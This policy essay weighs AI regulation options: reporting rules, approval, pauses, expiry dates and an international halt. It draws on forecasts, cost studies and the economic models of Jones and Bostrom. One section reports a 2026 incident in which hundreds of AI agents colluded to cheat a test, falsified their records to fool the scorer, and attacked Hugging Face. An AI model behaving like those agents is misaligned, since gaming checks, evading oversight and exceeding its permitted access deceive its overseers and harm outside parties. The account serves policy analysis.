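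### How long a later rule would take

The value of p depends on how quickly legislators act as well as on AI. In California, Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027, 22 months later. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, more than four years later, and fines a year after that.

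These laws were fairly mild. A stricter one would meet more opposition and might need a new agency. Congress has passed no comparable law, so a federal rule that legislators start writing in January 2027 could easily take until 2029.

Governments can act much faster with powers they already have. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 within three days of its release. This speed reduces p, but only for dangers officials know about.

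### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks on it. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team studied test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people.

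They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain why Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speedup. They also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before. METR's finding is narrower and mostly concerns tasks with clear right answers, such as programming problems. Progress on messier work may be slower. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and Lorica notes that it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other AI developers, so readers have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

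Even so, the acceleration is probably real. METR had no financial reason to favor Anthropic's researchers, and every version of the estimate is above 1. But governments would have much less time to act if the speed-up were 2.9 than if it were 1.4.

### What the forecasters think

Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved their forecasts sharply earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

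They checked this by extending recent trends, some in a straight line and one exponentially, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also restricted their full model to futures that match METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. In August, however, even the model's most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of the acceleration that METR's numbers implied for November.

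The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts considerably. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of programming three to five years later than its previous model did. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, had moved his forecast for the same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only a slight further change. A forecast this unstable is not much use for choosing a month to act, but all three changes in 2026 were toward earlier dates.

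The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as reported by Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that he sees a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes many of these changes as responses to METR's report. Forecasts that change in response to the same redacted evidence do not independently confirm one another.

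Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they agreed that the difference between their views was not huge and that the world needs a plan either way.

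These forecasts give only one of the two factors in p, which is the chance that superintelligence arrives before a later rule multiplied by the chance that it then causes the harm. If the later rule comes in 2029, p is at most 0.2 on Erdil's figure. If superintelligence is also as likely as not to go badly, p is 0.1, and the light rule's expected benefits just equal its drawbacks. For the heavy rule to beat the light one, someone who puts the chance of superintelligence before 2029 at 60% would have to think it at least 78% likely to go badly.

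But if the harm is 1,000, p only has to exceed about 0.05, which Erdil's 20% would satisfy if superintelligence had a 1 in 4 chance of going badly. The size of the harm and the cost of the rule therefore affect the result more than the difference between the two forecasters does. Harm from weaker systems, including deliberate misuse, would raise p for both forecasters.

### What happened at Hugging Face

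The July 2026 break-in is the best evidence so far about how such systems behave when they go wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs it from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents.

On 8 July OpenAI began a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks, and while looking for a way to cheat, they noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. One of them used the store to set up a message board. More than 50 agents joined within hours, and about 1,200 eventually did.

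The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they believed that the automated scorer would also read their records to check how they had obtained the answers, so they set out to fool it. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. On 11 July, about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. They had also found a way to falsify their records, though METR saw this in only about 7% of the records it evaluated.

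The agents attacked another company to get around a check they feared the scorer would make, but OpenAI had never set the scorer up to make it.

In its investigation, METR relied heavily on AI agents that it calls often unreliable, because much of the material was too long for people to read. It also did not examine OpenAI's later loss of control over some of its own computers. But the public learned much more about the attack from the investigation. People had previously thought that one or two agents carried it out, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

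The attack can be read as a sign that the danger has arrived. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days, against instructions they understood, and the company did not notice in time. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her own view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If later agents are better at hiding their actions, the next incident might be harder to detect and reconstruct.

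The other reading is that the incident had specific causes and calls for specific rules. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, connected them through a store that did not keep users apart, and did not monitor them closely enough. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. Without defining superintelligence, a law could require developers to isolate agents during dangerous tests, monitor them continuously, keep records that the agents cannot alter, and warn any outside victim at once.

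The narrow rules are worth adopting on either reading. Ball says governments should respond once a problem has taken shape, and this one has. But better isolation would only have removed the agents' opportunity to cheat and attack. They were already willing to do both before the test, and a law can't simply order companies to train that willingness out, because nobody has a reliable way to do so. In the model above, the break-in barely changes the estimate of when superintelligence will arrive, but it raises p by making it more likely that a powerful system would do something its developers never intended.

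### Rules that wait for a measurement

Congress could pass a strict rule now that takes effect only when AI reaches a measured level of ability. Amodei took a similar approach when he waited for one definite risk before asking for compulsory tests. A trigger written into law in advance would save the year or more that legislators usually need after they decide to act.

American air pollution law works partly like this. When an area exceeds the federal limit for ozone, the state has to plan stricter controls, and Congress doesn't need to vote again. But tests of AI are much less reliable than ozone monitors.

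Suppose that in the model the heavy rule costs 15 only if the trigger fires. The trigger has a 60% chance of firing in time if harm is coming, and a 10% chance of a false alarm if it is not. The delayed rule is then worth 16.5p − 1.5. At p = 0.3 that is about 3.5, compared with 2 for the light rule and −3 for the heavy rule imposed from the start. If the trigger has only a 20% chance of firing in time, the delayed rule is worth less than 0.5 at the same p, and the light rule is better.

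Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research gives some idea of how a trigger might work in practice. One test was whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's progress. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document, where it conceded that a speedup of more than 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

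METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. A strict law with the same trigger might have halted a fairly safe model. It might also have had no effect, because a company that must halt at a value of 2 has a strong incentive to argue that the value is only 1.97.

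Under a better law, an outside evaluator with access to the unredacted evidence could decide instead of the company, and the consequences could come in steps. At an estimated speed-up of 1.5, for example, a company might have to admit permanent inspectors. At 2, it might have to get permission before the next large training run unless it could show that the estimate was too high. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, so a wrong measurement would do less damage with steps than with a single cutoff.

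A delayed rule would also have to be triggered by a model weaker than the one people fear. If Barnett is right that nobody can verify that a dangerous model has been deleted, a test that detects one after training comes too late. Legislators would have to guess which ability in weaker models is a good warning, so the rule still involves some of the prediction that Ball wants to avoid.

### Laws that expire

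An expiry date addresses Ball's worry more directly. If a law ends after two or three years unless legislators renew it, a mistake should not last forever, and supporters have to show that the law worked. The Sanders-Casar bill does the reverse, continuing its pause until a new department is ready to end it.

Expiry dates have had mixed results. Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then kept renewing some of them until March 2020. The ten-year federal ban on assault weapons ended on schedule in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. A law can also lapse despite wide support. One on sharing information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025, during a dispute over the federal budget.

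An expiry date also can't undo everything a law did while it was in force. Small companies that closed because of a pause would not reopen when it ended, and their larger competitors would keep the market. Those competitors could also spend the pause buying chips and preparing for it to expire.

A lapse in a reporting law would do less damage than a lapse in a ban. A company can file its missing reports once Congress restores the law, but it may be impossible to get rid of a superintelligence that someone trained during a six-week gap in a ban.

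## What each level of regulation costs and buys

The costs in the simple model above, 1 for the light rule and 15 for the heavy rule, were invented. Economists and government agencies have estimated some of the real costs of regulation, though mostly for other industries. There are hardly any estimates of how much a rule on frontier AI improves safety.

Regulated companies spend money on compliance, small companies may close or never start, useful products may arrive later, and a country that slows its own companies may lose some of its lead over others. The size of each of these drawbacks can vary widely within a single rule.

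| Level | Compliance | Small companies | Delayed benefits | National lead | Measured gain in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special policy | Nothing extra | No effect | None | No loss | None |
| Reporting rules | Perhaps $10 million a year for a large developer | Little effect if the law exempts them | Almost none | Almost no loss | None so far |
| Approval before release | Higher, with no good estimate | Depends on the thresholds; worst for open-weight developers | Probably weeks for each model | Small if reviews are quick | A few individual cases |
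| Pause or prohibition | Low, because companies simply stop | Small developers covered by the rule stop too | Possibly years | Possibly all of it | None; only theoretical models |

### Do reporting rules cost almost nothing?

Winter and Bullock compare the burden of the abandoned federal reporting rule to "one email" every few months. The Commerce Department's 2024 estimate was higher, at about 5,000 hours of work a year for up to 15 companies. That comes to 333 hours each, or about two months of one person's time. At $200 an hour, each company would have spent about $67,000 a year, a trivial amount for a developer of frontier models.

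The state laws require more work from developers, but there seems to be no official estimate of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs them. California requires its agencies to estimate the economic effects of major regulations, but the legislature doesn't have to do this for statutes. New York's new AI office will have to discuss costs when it proposes rules, so the first official estimate may come from there.

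As a rough estimate, suppose a developer needs 25 people, at $400,000 a year each, to write frameworks, prepare reports and check for incidents. The total is $10 million a year, which is 2% of revenue for a company that has just passed the $500 million revenue threshold and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. The extra cost is probably lower because, as Winter and Bullock point out, companies were already writing similar documents voluntarily.

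Winter and Bullock concede drawbacks beyond staff time. Publishing trade secrets can hurt innovation, conflicting state laws would be expensive to follow, and whistleblower protections may bring some frivolous lawsuits. Audits are a further expense. Winter and Bullock's claim is therefore about right for the largest companies and for simple reporting, but less accurate for a company just above the threshold that has to pay an outside auditor.

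The European Union published cost estimates for a different part of its AI Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. A supporting study by Renda and colleagues (2021) found that a company with no quality management system might also spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up. Because that cost is fixed, it is much harder for small companies to bear than for large ones.

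Mueller (2021), at a think tank affiliated with ITIF, used the same study to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Renda's team replied convincingly that he had misused their numbers by taking the highest overhead, which was for companies that did not yet meet any of the requirements, and applying it far too widely. Neither side estimated the cost of regulating frontier models, because legislators added rules for those models to the Act later.

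Nobody has measured whether reporting prevents accidents. California's first incident figures will include only the accidents that companies reported, so researchers won't be able to tell from them how many were avoided. Researchers would also need to compare these companies with similar ones that the law doesn't cover, and there are few of those because nearly all the leading American developers do business in California.

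### What happened to small firms in France and on Google Play

The most careful study of how regulation affects innovation in general is Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen's *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023). It uses a threshold in French labor law. A firm that reaches 50 employees takes on new duties, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff. If these duties discourage innovation, firms just below the threshold should behave differently from the rest.

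The share of firms with new patents drops sharply just below the 50-employee threshold. When foreign demand for their products grew, firms just below the threshold increased their innovation much less than other firms did, apparently because growth would have pushed them over it. Using a model of the whole economy based on these patterns, the study estimates that the rules acted like a 2.5% tax on profits and reduced total innovation by about 5.4%. The loss was almost entirely in incremental inventions. Radical inventions were hardly affected, because a firm that expects to grow far beyond 50 employees has little reason to stay below the threshold.

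Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, seems to have had a much larger effect on mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the law took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared, most of them with few users, and the number of new apps fell by half. The drop in new apps mattered more, because developers can't predict which apps will succeed, so fewer attempts mean fewer successes. The paper estimates that in the long run the law reduced the value consumers got from apps by about a third, but it does not put a value on the privacy they gained.

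These results carry over only partly to frontier AI. The GDPR covered a student with one app as well as Google, while most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A law without such a threshold might do to AI start-ups what the GDPR did to app developers. Laws with a threshold are more like the French case, but a French manufacturer that might add two employees a year can realistically stay at 49, whereas an AI company whose revenue doubles every year would lose far more by staying below $500 million than it would save on compliance.

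Approval rules could distort companies' decisions more. An open-weight developer could not meet Anthropic's security requirements, so it would have a strong reason to keep its models below the compute threshold. The rules would affect few companies, but each might matter a lot. DeepSeek, for example, was little known outside the industry before its 2025 model.

### What approval costs

Drug regulation provides the best evidence on approval, because economists have measured both the delay and the harm. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge companies fees and hire more reviewers in return for faster decisions. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. On worst-case assumptions, they found that drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe lost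 patients at most about 56,000 years. Slow reviews had therefore lost patients more years of life than they saved, and paying for more reviewers reduced the delay without abolishing the tests.

The comparison is limited because economists can't count the harm from an AI catastrophe that has never happened. They can count the harm on both sides for drugs, because a bad drug harms the people who take it before the agency withdraws it. The study supports hiring enough evaluators, but it can't show how strict they should be.

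For AI, the only delays observed so far are the improvised ones of June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days, and the public waited 12 days for GPT-5.6 after its limited release. Customers could use older models in the meantime, which suggests they lost little. If a 30-day delay also held up the discovery of a drug by 30 days, it would add about 1% to the seven or eight years that Amodei says regulators take to approve one.

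Such delays don't add up from one model to the next if the company can train a successor while it waits, so the public would stay a month behind. But this also limits the benefit of approval, which hardly slows development inside the company. The measurable gain from June was one new safety filter on Fable, and nobody has published figures on how many attacks it stopped.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

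A long pause or a ban gives up whatever superintelligence would have done for people during that time. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones uses a model to compare those benefits with the risk of extinction. He starts with an AI that raises living standards by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and considers how long people should run it.

The answer depends on how much people value staying alive compared with getting richer. American estimates put the value of a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. As people get richer, that multiple rises, because they have more to lose and another dollar matters less to them. In the model it is worth running the AI until the multiple equals the growth rate divided by the risk:

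10% ÷ 1% = 10

When people would stop then depends on how quickly the multiple rises from 6 to 10. Economists describe this with gamma, which is higher if extra money loses its value faster. If gamma is 1, people would stop after 40 years, when they were 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If gamma is 2, they would stop after four and a half years, when they were 57% richer, and accept a risk of about 4%. If the AI were twice as dangerous, with a risk of 2% a year, the ratio would be 5, which is already below 6, so they should never switch it on.

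In a second version, the whole risk comes when people first adopt the AI. Jones also lets AI lengthen lives by cutting the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Gamma | 10% growth, same lifespans | 10% growth, death rate halved | Unlimited wealth, same lifespans | Unlimited wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
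| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In Jones's model, if gamma is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies very little risk. Longer lives justify much more, because lives are also what is at risk. The model therefore supports rushing to cure diseases much more strongly than rushing to get rich.

Giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, since extinction would also prevent future lives. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk in the case of unlimited wealth with a gamma of 2 rises from 30% to 91%, because every future generation would live longer too. This result assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would halve it anyway in a century or two, the benefit of AI would be much smaller.

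The model compares using AI now with never using it, so it suits a permanent ban better than a pause. Jones says it leaves out the possibility that waiting could make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added the option of pausing. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that some pauses were worthwhile after all.

### Bostrom on when to launch

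Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide audience, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He argues that doing without it is not safe either, because everyone alive today will die of something. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counts only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work.

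He first compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching is better when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

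Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom's results on delay are more useful. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year before the launch and that safety research cuts the remaining risk by a fixed percentage every year. These are some of the best delays according to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
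|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is most useful if safety improves at a moderate speed. If safety research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, people die waiting for a small improvement. The results also depend on other assumptions, such as how much people value later years. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies a delay of 29 years instead of none.

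Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year because it gives people an average of 40 more years to live. But real death rates are low for most people and rise with age. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, so the death rate in his model is more than three times too high for the first years of a delay. With 0.75% in his formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year is about 11 years instead of 8 months. The case for moving fast is therefore much weaker than the table suggests, unless safety research is very slow.

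Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is late, after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it fully. They could then study the real system and use it to help with safety research, so a few months might improve safety more than years of earlier work. This is a reason against an immediate pause like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill. But it assumes that developers can keep such a system contained while they study it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that they can, and OpenAI failed to contain a much weaker system.

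His models also partly support approval rules. In one version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and it fails each safety test with a probability equal to the risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five, so one pass would mean little. Repeated tests still help, but only if developers are willing to act on the results by launching sooner after a series of passes and waiting longer after a series of failures.

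Bostrom does not claim that his models are enough to decide policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as an exemption for national security that moves the work into the military, or a stockpile of better chips that causes a sudden jump when the pause ends. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favor of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's argument implies that older people, including Häggström, who is 58, have more to gain from an early launch, but that depends on how likely they think the launch is to kill them.

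### How much safety must a ten-year delay buy?

A simpler calculation avoids most of these assumptions. Suppose that 0.75% of people die each year and that superintelligence would have a 50% chance of preventing those deaths. A ten-year delay then costs:

10 × 0.75% × 0.5 = 3.75% of people now alive

That is about 300 million people. Extinction would kill everyone, so the delay breaks even if it reduces the risk of extinction by 3.75 percentage points. How hard that is to achieve depends on how high the risk is to begin with.

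| Extinction risk without the delay | Risk after ten years at which the delay breaks even | Yearly fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Impossible, because the delay can remove at most 3 points | None is enough |
| 5% | 1.25% | 13% |
| 10% | 6.25% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 16.25% | 2.1% |
| 50% | 46.25% | 0.8% |

Someone who puts the risk at 50% should favor a delay if they expect even slow progress in safety research. At 3%, they should reject a ten-year delay even if it would solve the problem completely, though a shorter delay might still be worthwhile.

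The calculation counts all deaths equally, but people who die in the next ten years are mostly old, while extinction would also kill children. If superintelligence would give the people it saved 15 more years on average, and extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the break-even figure falls to about 1.4 points. If superintelligence would give everybody 1,400 years, as Bostrom assumes, age hardly matters and the figure stays near 3.75.

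Counting future generations changes the answer far more. Suppose that 100 billion people will be born if humanity survives. Extinction would then mean losing about 108 billion lives and the delay would still mean losing 0.3 billion, so the delay would break even if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 0.3 percentage points. Bostrom similarly argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified if they made extinction less likely. But delay could also prolong other dangers. If nuclear war or an engineered pandemic carried a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would have removed that risk, ten years of delay would add about 1 percentage point of risk. The delay would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than that, however many future people there are.

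If delay doesn't make AI safer, the 300 million people die and the risk of extinction stays the same, or might even rise for the reasons Bostrom lists. Whether delay makes AI safer is the largest gap in the evidence on pauses and bans. Nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk of extinction, and there is no agreed way to measure that risk. Jones and Bostrom have to assume these numbers, as does anyone who uses the table.

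### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to better secure its model weights and to improve alignment, which is how reliably its models do what people intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

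Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The AI Futures Project disagreed about how much it affects the pace of AI. In the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

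A six-week delay in pretraining sets Anthropic back by only a few days because the rest of its research continues. Engineers can keep testing better algorithms, improving existing models and using those models to write code. When pretraining starts in January, it can use everything they have learned, so the new model will probably be better than one started in November. Competitors also keep working, and if one is only a month or two behind, it can reach the same capabilities at about the time it would have anyway.

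A stricter rule would have to slow the research itself. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimate how much time such measures would gain.

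| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late at Anthropic | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to full automation of AI research (Lifland) |
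| At most 15% of computing power for research that makes AI more capable | About a year to an intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

The waiting periods gain fairly little time because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A cap on computing power gains more because it also limits experiments. These estimates are not independent, since Lifland, Larsen and Dean all write for the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock used its model. Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might gain "an extra year or two", and only the cap comes close to that. Larsen and Dean think even that extra year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover.

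Anthropic wanted safety work and better protection for the model weights as well as time. A hundred people working on safety for six weeks do about as much work as one person does in 12 years, and the added protection could matter even if the next model arrives only two days late. By the arithmetic above, the reduction in extinction risk needed to offset a delay of two and a half days is less than 0.003 percentage points. The extra work may well achieve that, but nobody has estimated its effect on risk.

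The delay seems to have cost Anthropic little. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Share prices move for many reasons, and the stock had fallen below its offer price the week before, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

Gaining only two or three days hardly affects the American lead, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most. A one-year cap could eliminate that lead if Chinese companies kept their present pace, but they might slow down too, because some of their progress depends on American work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and fewer good algorithms to steal.

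## Would limits hold across borders?

If China did not slow down too, a year of American restraint could erase the American lead. Many opponents of strict national rules start from this worry. They expect whoever builds superintelligence first to gain a decisive military and economic advantage. If one country held back, they argue, another would build it anyway and gain that advantage, perhaps under a hostile or less careful government.

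### How much the race objection proves

The objection hardly applies to reporting rules, because writing reports takes little time away from research. It applies somewhat more to rules requiring approval before release, but a company can keep working on its next model while it waits. Since 2023, China has itself required a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, mainly to control political content.

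In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a worldwide halt, so they have no reason to exaggerate how little an American pause would achieve. Epoch AI similarly estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps from 4 to 14 months. Scher and colleagues expect that another country would probably catch up within a couple of years even if the United States and China both stopped.

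These estimates concern catching up with today's best models, and nobody knows how much further superintelligence is. The objection also assumes that the winner could control what it built. Suppose that winning the race is worth 10 to a country, losing it costs 10, and a superintelligence that escapes control costs everyone 100. If both countries race, each is equally likely to win. With a 20% chance of losing control, country A can expect:

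| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0 | −28 |
| A races | −12 | −20 |

If B races, A does better by racing too. But if B holds back, A does better by holding back too, because winning is not worth a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the chance of losing control is below about 9%, A does better by racing whatever B does. At 5%, for example, A does better by racing even though both countries would be better off if neither raced.

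The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what an agreement would have to do. If both governments think the danger is large, each mainly needs assurance that the other has stopped. If they think it is small, each will be tempted to cheat, so the agreement also has to detect and punish cheating. The race objection shows that a country should be reluctant to stop alone, which is also a reason to negotiate, but it doesn't show in either case that racing is the best outcome.

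### The proposed halt, step by step

Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement for this purpose. It would work as follows:

1. The United States and China lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful countries could join later. They try to get every country to sign, but keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly.
2. Members ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
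3. Members locate existing AI chips and track new ones as factories produce them. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
4. Inspectors with continuous physical access to these facilities check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later replace some of the inspections.
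5. Members ban research that would lead toward superintelligence or make the monitoring fail. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars stays legal.
6. Members stop exporting AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out. They answer violations with diplomacy and sanctions first, and may then disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

Intelligence and police agencies would look for the chips by combining sales records, data on electricity use, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers. Relying on owners to volunteer their chips for monitoring would not be enough, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some.

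Checking for banned research is harder. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it, so governments could interview many of them. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

The halt might last for decades. Members might lift it once researchers had been successfully solving alignment problems for years, had agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence, and could develop it in a project that the whole world monitored. Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the restrictions in stages.

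### How low the caps are

The upper cap is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53 and a tenth of that in the Sanders-Casar bill. It would ban training new models on the scale of most leading models since 2023, but people could keep using existing ones. The figures below for DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b come from Scher and colleagues, and most of the others are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Model | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | The same run under the agreement |
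|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 2 × 10^21 | Free to go ahead |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | Needs approval and monitoring |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | Banned |
| gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | 5 × 10^24 | Banned |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | Banned |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Banned; 500 times the cap |

The newest models of 2026 have probably used more, but their developers do not publish the totals.

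Scher and colleagues set the cap this low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms would weaken any cap. They cite a trend of efficiency tripling each year, the low end of Barnett's range. If that continued, training with 10^24 FLOP three years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, slightly more than GPT-4 used.

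The same trend threatens the limit of 16 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is too slow to be useful. After three years of improving algorithms, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 67 days, outside any monitored facility. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Counting chips would not reveal another such jump in advance, so Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, although they call that "normally a bad idea".

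Even now, the caps would not prevent some kinds of progress. The 26-minute mathematics training described earlier, for example, used 16 H100 chips, exactly the number that could stay unmonitored. The ban on research might cover such work, but inspectors would have no reason to visit.

### What its supporters concede

Scher and colleagues list substantial drawbacks to the halt. It would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead. Inspections could leak sensitive information. A government could use centralized data centers and lists of AI researchers to control its own people, though Scher and colleagues think a race would be worse, because it could leave a handful of people in control of a superintelligence.

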